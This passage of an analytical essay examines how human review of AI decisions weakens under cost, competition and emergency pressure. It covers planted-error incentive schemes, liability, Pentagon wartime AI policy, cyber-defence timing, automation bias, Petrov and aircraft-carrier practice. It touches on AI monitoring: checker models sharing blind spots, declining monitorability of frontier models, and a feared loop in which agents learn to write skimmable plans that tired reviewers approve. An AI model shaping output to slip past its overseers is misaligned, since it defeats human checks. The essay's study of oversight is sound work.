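| 1% | 50 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5% |

In the same units, an effort of 0.5 costs her only 0.125. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer pays about 500 per task to get that effort, and the errors that get through fall from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 2,000.

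Pay need not be linear, and for accuracy-based pay in general Yin and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, it grows as *C* log(1/*p*), still without a ceiling. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this bound triples, while the linear one rises a hundredfold. However, the proof requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate, and an employer who knows *p* can do better. At 0.1%, a bonus of about 824 for every batch of 1,000 answers without a mistake would also hold effort at 0.5, at an average cost of 0.5 per task. But somebody would have to check all 1,000 answers, which is the job the employer hired the reviewer to do.

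The theorem also assumes that pay never falls below zero. If the employer could fine the reviewer 500 for each error that got through, she would again choose an effort of 0.5, and at an error rate of 0.1% her expected fine would be only 0.25 per task. Few employees could pay such a fine or would sign a contract that included it. A conscience works like a fine, since a doctor who dreads harming a patient has a reason to check that doesn't depend on a bonus. But that reason also weakens as errors become rarer, unless the dread is very strong.

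The contracting paradox also assumes that employers cannot observe reviewers' effort, which is not always true. Cigna could see how fast its doctors worked, and its scorecards encouraged them to work faster, so the paradox does not explain those denials. It fits better where an employer wants careful review but cannot tell whether it is getting it. Even there, money is only part of the problem. In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), a worker who overrates the AI reduces their effort so much that improving the AI makes joint results worse over some range.

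Some experimental evidence supports the general idea that reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes participants who engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were clearer to them. Making review easier may therefore be cheaper than paying more for it.

### Planting errors on purpose

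Ordinary spot checks do not escape the paradox, because the AI gets most of the spot-checked tasks right as well. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. On a random fraction ρ of tasks the employer shows the reviewer an AI answer that it knows to be wrong, and it pays her a bonus *b* if she corrects it. She cannot tell in advance which tasks these are, so she has a reason to check all of them. With the same simple functions as before, she chooses

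*e* = ρ*b*,

and the AI's own error rate has dropped out of the formula.

If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks, a bonus of 10 holds the reviewer's effort at 0.5. The employer pays the bonus only when she catches a planted error, so the expected cost is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task, whether the AI is wrong one time in ten or one time in a million. Base pay and the cost of preparing the planted errors are extra.

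The scheme depends on reviewers not recognising the planted errors. An employer can create them by altering correct AI answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may leave a recognisable pattern, or it can reuse genuine AI mistakes that somebody caught earlier, which look natural but may be scarce. A reviewer's effort on a task depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain a planted error. If she guesses 4% for an ordinary task rather than the true 5%, her effort on it falls to 0.4. If she can always tell which tasks contain planted errors, she stops checking the rest.

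In tests on survey and protein data, the method cost roughly 70 to 80% less than the alternatives for the same statistical precision. The reviewers in those tests were simulated and responded to bonuses much as the model predicts, so the savings are weak evidence of what would happen with real employees. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that planting errors among people's work is feasible, although it used the errors to measure attention, not to reward it. Planting errors is harder in live systems, because someone has to remove a false target or a wrongful denial of benefits before anybody acts on it.

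Planted errors make it affordable to pay reviewers for effort, but the effort may still not be worth the money. At an error rate of 10%, a reviewer with an effort of 0.5 catches a real mistake about once in 20 tasks, and each catch costs about 5 in bonuses. At an error rate of 0.1%, she catches one in about 2,000 tasks, and each catch costs about 500, which a company will pay only if missing the mistake would cost it more.

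### When checking pays for itself

The main objection to the competition argument is that the cost of a mistake to the company depends on liability, customers and insurers, which could reverse the argument's conclusion. Suppose that an AI system gets 1% of cases wrong, that each error costs a customer $1,000, and that a $2 review catches half of the errors. Each review then prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $5 of harm.

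If the company must compensate every wronged customer in full, a case costs it $7 with review ($2 for the reviewer and $5 for the errors she misses) and $10 without, so competition favours the firm that keeps review. If only one wronged customer in five gets compensation, the same case costs $3 with review and $2 without, and the firm that keeps review risks being undercut. The errors do the same harm under both compensation rates. Hendrycks's prediction therefore depends on both competition and somebody other than the company bearing most of the damage.

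If the AI's error rate in this example fell to 0.1%, the $2 review would prevent only 50 cents of harm, and even a company that paid for every error would be right to drop it. Some of the checks that competition removes are therefore not worth keeping, at least where errors are small and money can fully compensate for them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends making AI companies legally liable and suggests strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it wasn't negligent. Companies would then buy insurance, and their prices would better reflect the damage they cause. An insurer could charge less to a firm that showed its reviewers were catching planted errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that deploying AI without verification is "privately rational" as long as firms keep the gains and others bear the rare catastrophes.

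Liability faces legal and practical obstacles, though. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) asks whether a firm could promise compensation to prove that it still employs people who can catch the AI's errors. Such a promise costs a capable firm less than an incapable one, so clients could in principle treat it as evidence. But a client who can prove fault only half the time would need a promise of twice the loss, and American and British courts may refuse to enforce agreed damages that look like a penalty. A firm may also be unable to pay. Bauer looked at ten pairings of an occupation with British or American conditions and found a sufficient promise possible in only two, software development and auditing in Britain. His figures are calibrated estimates, and he runs a compliance consultancy, but the obstacles are real. Where the law blocks a larger promise, he suggests better logs and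 audit trails, which make fault easier to prove.

He also finds that reviewers find it harder to stay capable as the AI improves, because they learn from its failures. He estimates that to maintain their skill, software developers must stay engaged in 75% of cases if their AI fails 30% of the time, and radiologists in 92% of cases if theirs fails 10% of the time. A company that wants to avoid liability would have to pay for that practice too.

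Customers can reward human review only if they can tell that it happened. Klarna, a payments company, publicised a chatbot that it said could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents. Qi and Wang report that the company later moved to bring people back, citing empathy and service quality. Customers notice poor service at once, but Cigna's customers received a letter with a doctor's signature and had no way of knowing about the 1.2-second reviews.

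In the economic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), competing firms can also verify more than is best for society. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which reduces the return each owner had expected. Unless the firms share a common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would leave society better off. When they do share one, verification has the further benefit of making losses less likely. The case for forcing firms to verify more is therefore strongest where one failure could hit many of them together, as it might if they all relied on the same AI model.

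Even under full liability, the company bears the penalty while an employee does the review. A firm that faces ruinous damages for each error still has to solve the problem that Bastani and Cachon described, and if it simply pays reviewers per correct answer, they will still skim. It can plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, or find other ways to observe effort. It can also hire an outside auditor or engineering firm to do the check. Such a firm has assets and a licence to lose, so it could bear a larger penalty than any employee could. An army has fewer of these options. It has no customers to lose during a war, and the people its mistakes harm can rarely sue.

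## The argument that in an emergency delay costs more than error

Companies that cut human review to keep up with rivals might all prefer a rule requiring every company to keep it. People who oppose review in emergencies would not want such a rule, because they think a ten-minute check does more harm than good if an attacker needs only five minutes, even if the reviewers worked for free.

### The Pentagon's wartime approach

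Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, applied this reasoning to military AI in a Pentagon strategy issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that his staff had to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He didn't define "alignment", a term AI researchers use for how closely a system does what people intend.

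Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas such as data sharing, testing, certification and contracting. He told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. In a speech at SpaceX, described in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the programme a "wartime-speed" agenda, though Hegseth's phrase in the strategy was "wartime footing".

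Most of this concerns checks made before a system is deployed, but the same reasoning applies to a reviewer who delays a strike. A commander who skips testing also has less idea how much review the system needs. Hegseth did not tell units to stop reviewing their AI systems' output, and the strategy neither requires nor forbids a human in the loop.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and other autonomous systems through all the armed forces. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, it will have "service-like authorities" and will both buy and operate equipment, so that troops and engineers can adapt it quickly. Hegseth said this adaptability was the lesson of Ukraine. The command needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for it. Each service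 will also set up a component command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. As Vincent describes it, the plan covers purchasing, careers and organisation but sets no new rule on who approves a strike.

### Attacks that outrun the analyst

The argument is most persuasive in cyber defence, where an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief calls it "arithmetic". The essay cites the Zero Day Clock, which security researchers maintain to track the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The researchers projected one minute by 2028. AI tools can now find a flaw and write the repair, but many organisations still require a person to approve it. The essay argues that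 this review step "ensures we lose" if the attacker needs only minutes.

Attackers also move fast once they are inside a network. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. For criminal groups in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Dov Yoran, the head of a startup that sells AI investigation software, says people cannot possibly respond fast enough to "machine-powered attacks". Both companies profit from this conclusion, and the figures don't support it in every case. A five-minute check is often fast enough against an intruder who takes half an hour, though it is useless against one who takes 27 seconds.

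Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more cautious. In its *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do, and he quotes the maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little if a tool crashes the victim's server, but a defender whose tool crashes it causes the kind of harm the defence was meant to prevent.

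### When a check is worth the wait

Neither Hegseth nor the essay gives a formula, but their reasoning amounts to one. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, *H* the harm an error does, and *D* the average cost of the delay. Without review, errors cost *p* × *H* per case on average. With review, the missed errors cost *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* and the wait costs *D*. The review is therefore worth keeping if

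*p* × *d* × *H* > *D*.

The case of a $2 review to catch $1,000 errors depended on the same comparison, except that the cost of review was wages rather than delay. The formula leaves out the loss when a reviewer blocks a correct action.

Suppose that a company's AI tool detects an apparent intruder on a server and proposes to disconnect it. Apart from CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, the numbers here are invented. One alarm in ten is false, and a false alarm takes the server offline for eight hours at $2,500 an hour, or $20,000. An analyst who takes ten minutes catches 80% of the false alarms, so the check saves

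0.1 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $1,600 per alarm.

Waiting does damage only when the intruder is real, which is nine times in ten. If intruders are equally likely to break out in any given minute, an average of 29 minutes gives them a chance of 1 − e^(−10/29), or about 29%, of doing so during the check. If each breakout costs $50,000, the delay costs

0.9 × 0.29 × $50,000 ≈ $13,000 per alarm.

The company should let the tool disconnect the server without waiting, but it can still have the analyst check afterwards and reconnect the server after ten minutes if the alarm was false. This moves the analyst from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and is by far the cheapest arrangement, leaving out wages.

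| Arrangement | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst checks before the tool acts | $400 | $13,000 | $13,400 |
| Nobody checks | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Tool acts, analyst checks within ten minutes | about $430 | $0 | about $430 |

The arithmetic therefore justifies postponing the review but not skipping it, and only if the company can undo the mistake. Suppose the server controls a furnace, and disconnecting it even briefly would ruin the furnace at a cost of $2 million. A check afterwards would come too late to prevent the damage. With the other numbers unchanged, a check beforehand would save $160,000 per alarm, far more than the $13,000 cost of the delay.

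The Cipher Brief essay accepts this distinction. It calls for different rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and does not argue for rushing to full autonomy in lethal decisions.

### How pressure makes review look useless

The formula treats *d* as a fixed property of the reviewer, but it depends heavily on how much time she has. Suppose a wave of attacks hits the company with the furnace. Alarms now wait almost ten minutes in a queue and then get a glance of a few seconds, so the analyst catches 5% of the false ones. The check saves

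0.1 × 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $10,000 per alarm,

which is less than the $13,000 cost of delay. By the formula, the company should drop the check, although the tool is no more accurate than before and a ruined furnace costs as much as ever. Only the review has got worse, because the company didn't have enough analysts. A manager who compares the hurried check with no check will reach the wrong answer. Restoring a proper check would save another $150,000 per alarm, which would pay for a lot of analysts.

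Writers on military AI expect *d* to fall in this way. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, published by the US National Defense University, argue that fast operations leave less time for deliberation and that people question a system less once it has performed well. They add that armed forces in a hurry are also tempted to skip continued evaluation, so commanders may not notice the decline. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, makes the stronger claim that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions". Both publications argue for these effects without measuring them. The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers was measured, but it shows the effect of repetition rather than urgency.

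If ARI is right that a supervisor catches almost nothing, that could be a reason to keep the weapon out of use, but also a reason to stop paying for the supervisor. The Cipher Brief essay describes a rubber-stamp review as the worst of both options because it adds delay without adding safety. Its author offers two alternatives. The first is to slow the system or narrow its task until a person can really check it, and the second is to admit that the system decides alone and design the controls accordingly. An organisation under pressure will find the second much easier because it requires neither extra staff nor a slower tempo.

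Raising *d* also requires some delay. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, also from the National Defense University, concedes that human involvement may slow operations but argues that the delay "can allow for more accurate discernment". Extending a review by a minute is worthwhile as long as it adds more to *p* × *d* × *H* than to *D*, so some reviews will last thirty seconds and others a week.

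### Who estimates the cost of waiting

The people who estimate *D* are usually under pressure or selling something faster, so they have a reason to set it high. Their estimates are rarely proved wrong, because nobody sees what would have happened with a longer wait. Hegseth's strategy requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy but no count of the errors that reviewers catch, so his officials will know much more about delay than about *d*.

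It is also easy to estimate *D* as if the alarm were certainly real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it on. If the launch had been real, his hesitation might have deprived his country of its chance to respond, but there were no missiles, so it did no harm. Waiting is likely to do less harm when the alarm is more doubtful, which is why the furnace calculation multiplies the damage from waiting by 0.9.

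Defenders of speed can reply that the people in danger know the danger best, and that a reviewer far from the front has her own reason to set *D* too low. That is fair, but they also need an estimate of *p*, which comes from testing. Deploying a new model within 30 days of its release leaves little time to test it, and results from the old model may not carry over. The Cipher Brief essay concedes that the evidence needed to trust most autonomous systems being fielded or considered does not exist. Hegseth could answer that newer models make fewer mistakes, so an army that waits for the tests keeps using a worse one. He may well be right about many office tasks, where a mistake does little harm, but for a weapon somebody would still have to measure the improvement.

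### Errors that nobody can undo

An AI-assisted error nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China during the Iran war. As Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, CNN reported in September that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship because it believed the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources believed it "almost started a war".

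CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI or how anyone found the error, so the case is not clear evidence that formal review works. It does show that the time between a report and an action can be valuable. A cargo ship is slow, so another hour spent checking the intelligence would probably have done little harm, although missing a real shipment of nuclear parts could also have been irreversible. With an incoming missile, either an error or a delay can kill people within a minute, and the formula is of little help if neither probability is known.

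The formula also treats each case separately, but errors can repeat. If the security tool mistakes a routine software update for an attack, it may disconnect 500 servers in a minute, at a cost of $10 million. An analyst who recognises the fault at the tenth alarm keeps the other 490 servers connected, so the formula understates the value of checking. Capping how many servers the tool may disconnect by itself would limit the damage, but it would also slow the response to a real attack on 500 servers.

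### An emergency without an end date

A high *D* during an attack can justify dropping a check for as long as the attack lasts. In his strategy, Hegseth asks officials to accept wartime trade-offs in a race with no stated end. Yet *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news item based on the department's release, describes the new command as the fastest "peacetime" operational shift in modern military history. If officials can declare an emergency in peacetime and never have to end it, the emergency exception becomes normal practice.

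An army can't build a drone fleet or train its operators after a war has started, so delay may do real harm even years before any fighting. That is a good reason to buy and test equipment quickly, but not to hurry a reviewer on a quiet day, when taking ten more minutes would do almost no harm. Hegseth's own timetable also leaves Congress a year to act on the command, and Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects all of Hegseth's latest initiatives to face a long process.

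### Commanders who want speed and care

Some senior officers accept the need for speed but reject the conclusion that people should stop checking. In May 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, called for a "reality check" on battlefield AI. Machines "can't be held accountable", he said in remarks quoted in Breaking Defense's *'Have to be very careful'* (2026), and he promised that there would always be a human in the loop when his forces used violence. Yet a few weeks earlier he had told the Senate that his command was focused on "eliminating friction, accelerating decision-making", according to Small Wars Journal's *SOF at the Edge* (2026). Ray Ramos, a veteran of a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, also argues for human judgement in his essay *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), though he knows that soldiers make mistakes.

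Asked about Bradley's remarks, a Pentagon official said the department was working on tools to find and strike targets faster. In the same SecurityWeek article, *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University says the public often underestimates how cautious the US military is with new technology. Commanders want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrongly identified targets because they want their missions to succeed. They therefore bear some of *H* themselves, unlike a company whose customers bear the consequences of its errors. But a commander will feel the harm sooner when he hits his own troops than when he hits civilians, so this restraint may protect civilians less well.

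Bradley himself says that whoever decides to use force must be confident that it will go only where intended. *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'* (White and Schogol, 2026) reports that his command tests its AI tools before deploying them. The Barrier Removal Board can waive such tests unless a statute requires them.

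## The argument that human approval was already a weak safeguard

When drift, competition or emergencies weaken human approval, safety suffers only if that approval was catching errors. Some researchers doubt that it was, because they think people are poor at overseeing automated systems even without pressure. In their view, pressure often removes a check that was already a formality.

### The operator's leftover job

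The argument is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, looked at industrial control rooms where operators supervised largely automatic plants. She observed that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the system and take over when it isn't working, and automation makes both tasks harder.

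Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching a screen, that experienced operator may perform like a novice. Operators also have to step in when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

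Watching is no easier, because experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides better than a person. The operator cannot check each decision as it happens, only whether it looks acceptable.

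Recent writers apply the same reasoning to AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them will stop noticing a strategic omission. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on an AI system's ready-made answers later missed even obvious errors.

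Pressure can still do harm. Bainbridge concluded that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they have time and are less effective when they don't. Rushing an operator therefore makes her less effective, unless automation has already eroded the skill she would have used.

### Policies that rely on abilities people rarely show

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Green argues that the stricter policies also fail, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

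Human overseers sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes too little. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output to its users can increase their trust even when the output is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

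Because reviewers also overturn correct answers, a review can be worse than none. With *p* again as the error rate and *d* as the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, let *f* be the share of correct answers that she wrongly overturns. If all errors are equally bad, review reduces the total only when

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose a human reviewer corrects 40% of an algorithm's errors and overturns 4% of its correct answers. If the algorithm gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, she removes 80 errors and adds 32, leaving 152. If it gets only 50 wrong, she removes 20 and adds 38, leaving 68. With these invented rates, she adds more errors than she removes once the algorithm's error rate falls below about 9%.

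The evidence is mixed. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The judges' decisions are also ambiguous, because a judge may detain someone for good reasons that the risk score doesn't take into account, though such reasons would not excuse the racial disparities.

Green's more serious charge is that promising human review makes officials comfortable with algorithms they should have rejected. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the score doesn't change sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries about error and bias apply in full.

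### Someone to blame

Ineffective reviewers can still be useful to their employers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly hold someone responsible for an automated system's failure when that person had little control over what the system did. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

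One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank, and the operators, misled by the readings they had, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the automation abruptly handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had flown mostly in aircraft where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying. They responded wrongly to a stall, and the plane hit the Atlantic within five minutes. American news reports focused on their mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them.

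Elish also describes a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and he might seek charges against the safety driver. She may have been looking at her phone, so she was hardly blameless, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge considered humanly impossible.

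Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer instead of the operator. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s, lawsuits and press coverage targeted the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests that this was partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known. Her cases illustrate the pattern of blaming operators, but they are too few to show how common it is.

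If she is right, an organisation under pressure has a reason to cut reviewers' time but keep their signatures. Green recounts that after Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In a department like that, pressure would remove what little scrutiny there was but leave the formal human approval in place.

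People who accept this argument disagree about what to do. Some would replace human approval with automated checks, some would ban any use that is safe only with a capable overseer, and others would redesign the overseer's job.

### Replacing approval with automated checks

Sometimes a person's involvement makes things worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. The manual tells pilots to try to "remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely, which strictly speaking puts them on the loop. Bainbridge also wanted automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds, whatever they cost to build.

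But a catapult launch is the same brief manoeuvre every time, so engineers can test the computer thoroughly. An AI agent's work varies much more, and checking it takes judgement, so in practice a second AI model often does the checking. Such a model can do better than people, as Anthropic's classifier did against its 1,053 human testers, but it may share blind spots with the model it checks.

Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one task out of 100 and the checker misses 10% of these mistakes. If it is equally likely to miss any of them, one task in 1,000 ends in harm. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, so it misses all of those and still misses 10% of the rest. Then it misses 55% of the mistakes overall, and about one task in 180 ends in harm. A person who catches few errors could still be a valuable addition if the checker misses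 those errors.

Automated checks also depend on seeing what an agent is doing. In the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

### Forbidding the use

Bainbridge accepted that some plants should not be built, because a failure would be too fast for people to handle, no reliable automatic response exists, and the damage would be unacceptable. Green similarly argues that the Wisconsin court, which would not have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

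He would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it and run experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, to find out whether people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has decided on surveillance technology since 2018. The agency would have to prove that its human oversight works before going ahead, whereas at Thiokol the burden of proof fell on the doubters.

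Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, even if oversight were perfect, because he thinks a more accurate system would still violate people's rights. This argument does not depend on evidence about how well reviewers perform.

A ban can also do harm, since it leaves people to decide without the algorithm's help. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants, and he would rely mostly on a trustworthy algorithm for routine decisions. His experiments might also mislead, because staff who catch errors at a comfortable pace in a laboratory may miss them in the week before a deadline. A useful test would have to reproduce that time pressure. During a war or a benefits backlog, the officials who would have to enforce a ban may be the ones who most want the tool.

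### Redesigning the overseer's job

Mitchell and colleagues don't want to give up on the overseer. They blame much of the failure on the way developers and employers set up the job, and they propose several changes:

- Users record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it does not anchor them.
- The agent asks for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and it presents related actions together.
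- Employers enforce breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Nobody approves output that they benefit from approving, and employers drop targets that discourage scrutiny.

They would also plant known errors, as Yin and colleagues proposed, but a missed error would trigger a break or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Some loss of trust might be an improvement for reviewers who trust an AI system too much.

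Bad oversight could also make later systems harder to oversee. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and tired users tend to approve plans that sound fluent and confident. Mitchell and colleagues fear that agents would learn to write plans that are easy to skim. They describe this as a possible feedback loop but do not measure it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation.

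Some of the measures have experimental support. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve results. But the measures have not been tested together, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike designs that stop them relying too much on AI. Tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree is also a form of workplace surveillance.

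Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and practice keep working even when an overseer's judgement is fading. But these measures take staff time, so an employer under pressure to clear a backlog will be tempted to cancel them.

### Petrov and the value of a rare catch

Defenders of human approval can answer that reviewers with a low average catch rate may still make a few extremely valuable catches. Suppose an organisation pays $2 each to review a million decisions, one of which contains an error that would cost $1 billion. A 5% chance of catching that error is worth $50 million, while the reviews cost $2 million. The chance might be much higher than the average catch rate if disastrous errors look strange, or lower if reviewers have stopped looking by the time one arrives.

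The best-known example of a person catching a machine's error is Stanislav Petrov's dismissal of the Soviet missile warning in the early hours of 26 September 1983. The satellite system had shown one launch and then four more, and the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Under the rules, the duty officer had to go by the computer. But Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). Radar operators had also seen nothing. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the alert's clarity made him suspicious, because he doubted that a target could pass all 28 or 29 levels of checks. He phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds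 as a launch.

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces whom Korducki interviewed, disputes the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors. Podvig says the alert went up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch. Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on their own soil, he says, and "nobody would've pressed the button" on the basis of the satellite data. He still admires Petrov's courage in contradicting a computer system the Soviet military was fiercely proud of. But if Podvig is right, other people and procedures would probably have stopped the error anyway, and Petrov's judgment mattered far less than the popular story suggests.

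A single success is also weak evidence of how often duty officers get such decisions right, and Petrov was unusual. The Week describes him as more of an engineer than a soldier, the deputy head of a department for combat algorithms, who wrote software and took shifts at least twice a month to see how the system worked. So he had the practice that Bainbridge's operators lacked. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and he believed that any of them would have reported an attack. Radar also gave him an independent source of information, and no rule limited how long he could think before reporting, although he knew that every second mattered. His case is therefore better evidence for redesigning the job than for putting just anyone in front of the screen.

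## The argument that institutions keep control or regain it

Petrov had practice at his job and a second source of information. An organisation that gave every reviewer both, even in a crisis, would not have to rely on an unusual officer being on duty. Proponents of the recovery view think that some organisations have done this for decades, and that others restore their checks after a failure.

### Fast and safe on a flight deck

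In the 1980s many researchers expected organisations that do complex, dangerous work at speed to fail badly eventually. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are to be expected where the parts of a system interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to respond. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts looked for exceptions and chose an electricity grid, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, all of which worked fast and seldom failed. Researchers came to call these high-reliability organisations.

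*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what the researchers saw on aircraft carriers. Jets take off and land on one short, moving deck among live bombs and running engines. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, half the officers leave each year, and almost the entire crew changes every forty months.

Even the most junior sailor on the deck has the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations without asking a superior. Officers may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one for being right. At Thiokol, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to stop the launch had to prove it was unsafe.

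The crew also check one another constantly. A landing jet hooks one of four cables, each connected to an engine below deck that absorbs the jet's momentum. Sailors set each engine by hand for the weight of the approaching aircraft. If they set it too heavy, the cable can tear the hook out, and if they set it too light, the jet can roll off the deck into the sea. Teams in separate compartments set the engines, two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people listen in. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words until something departs from the routine.

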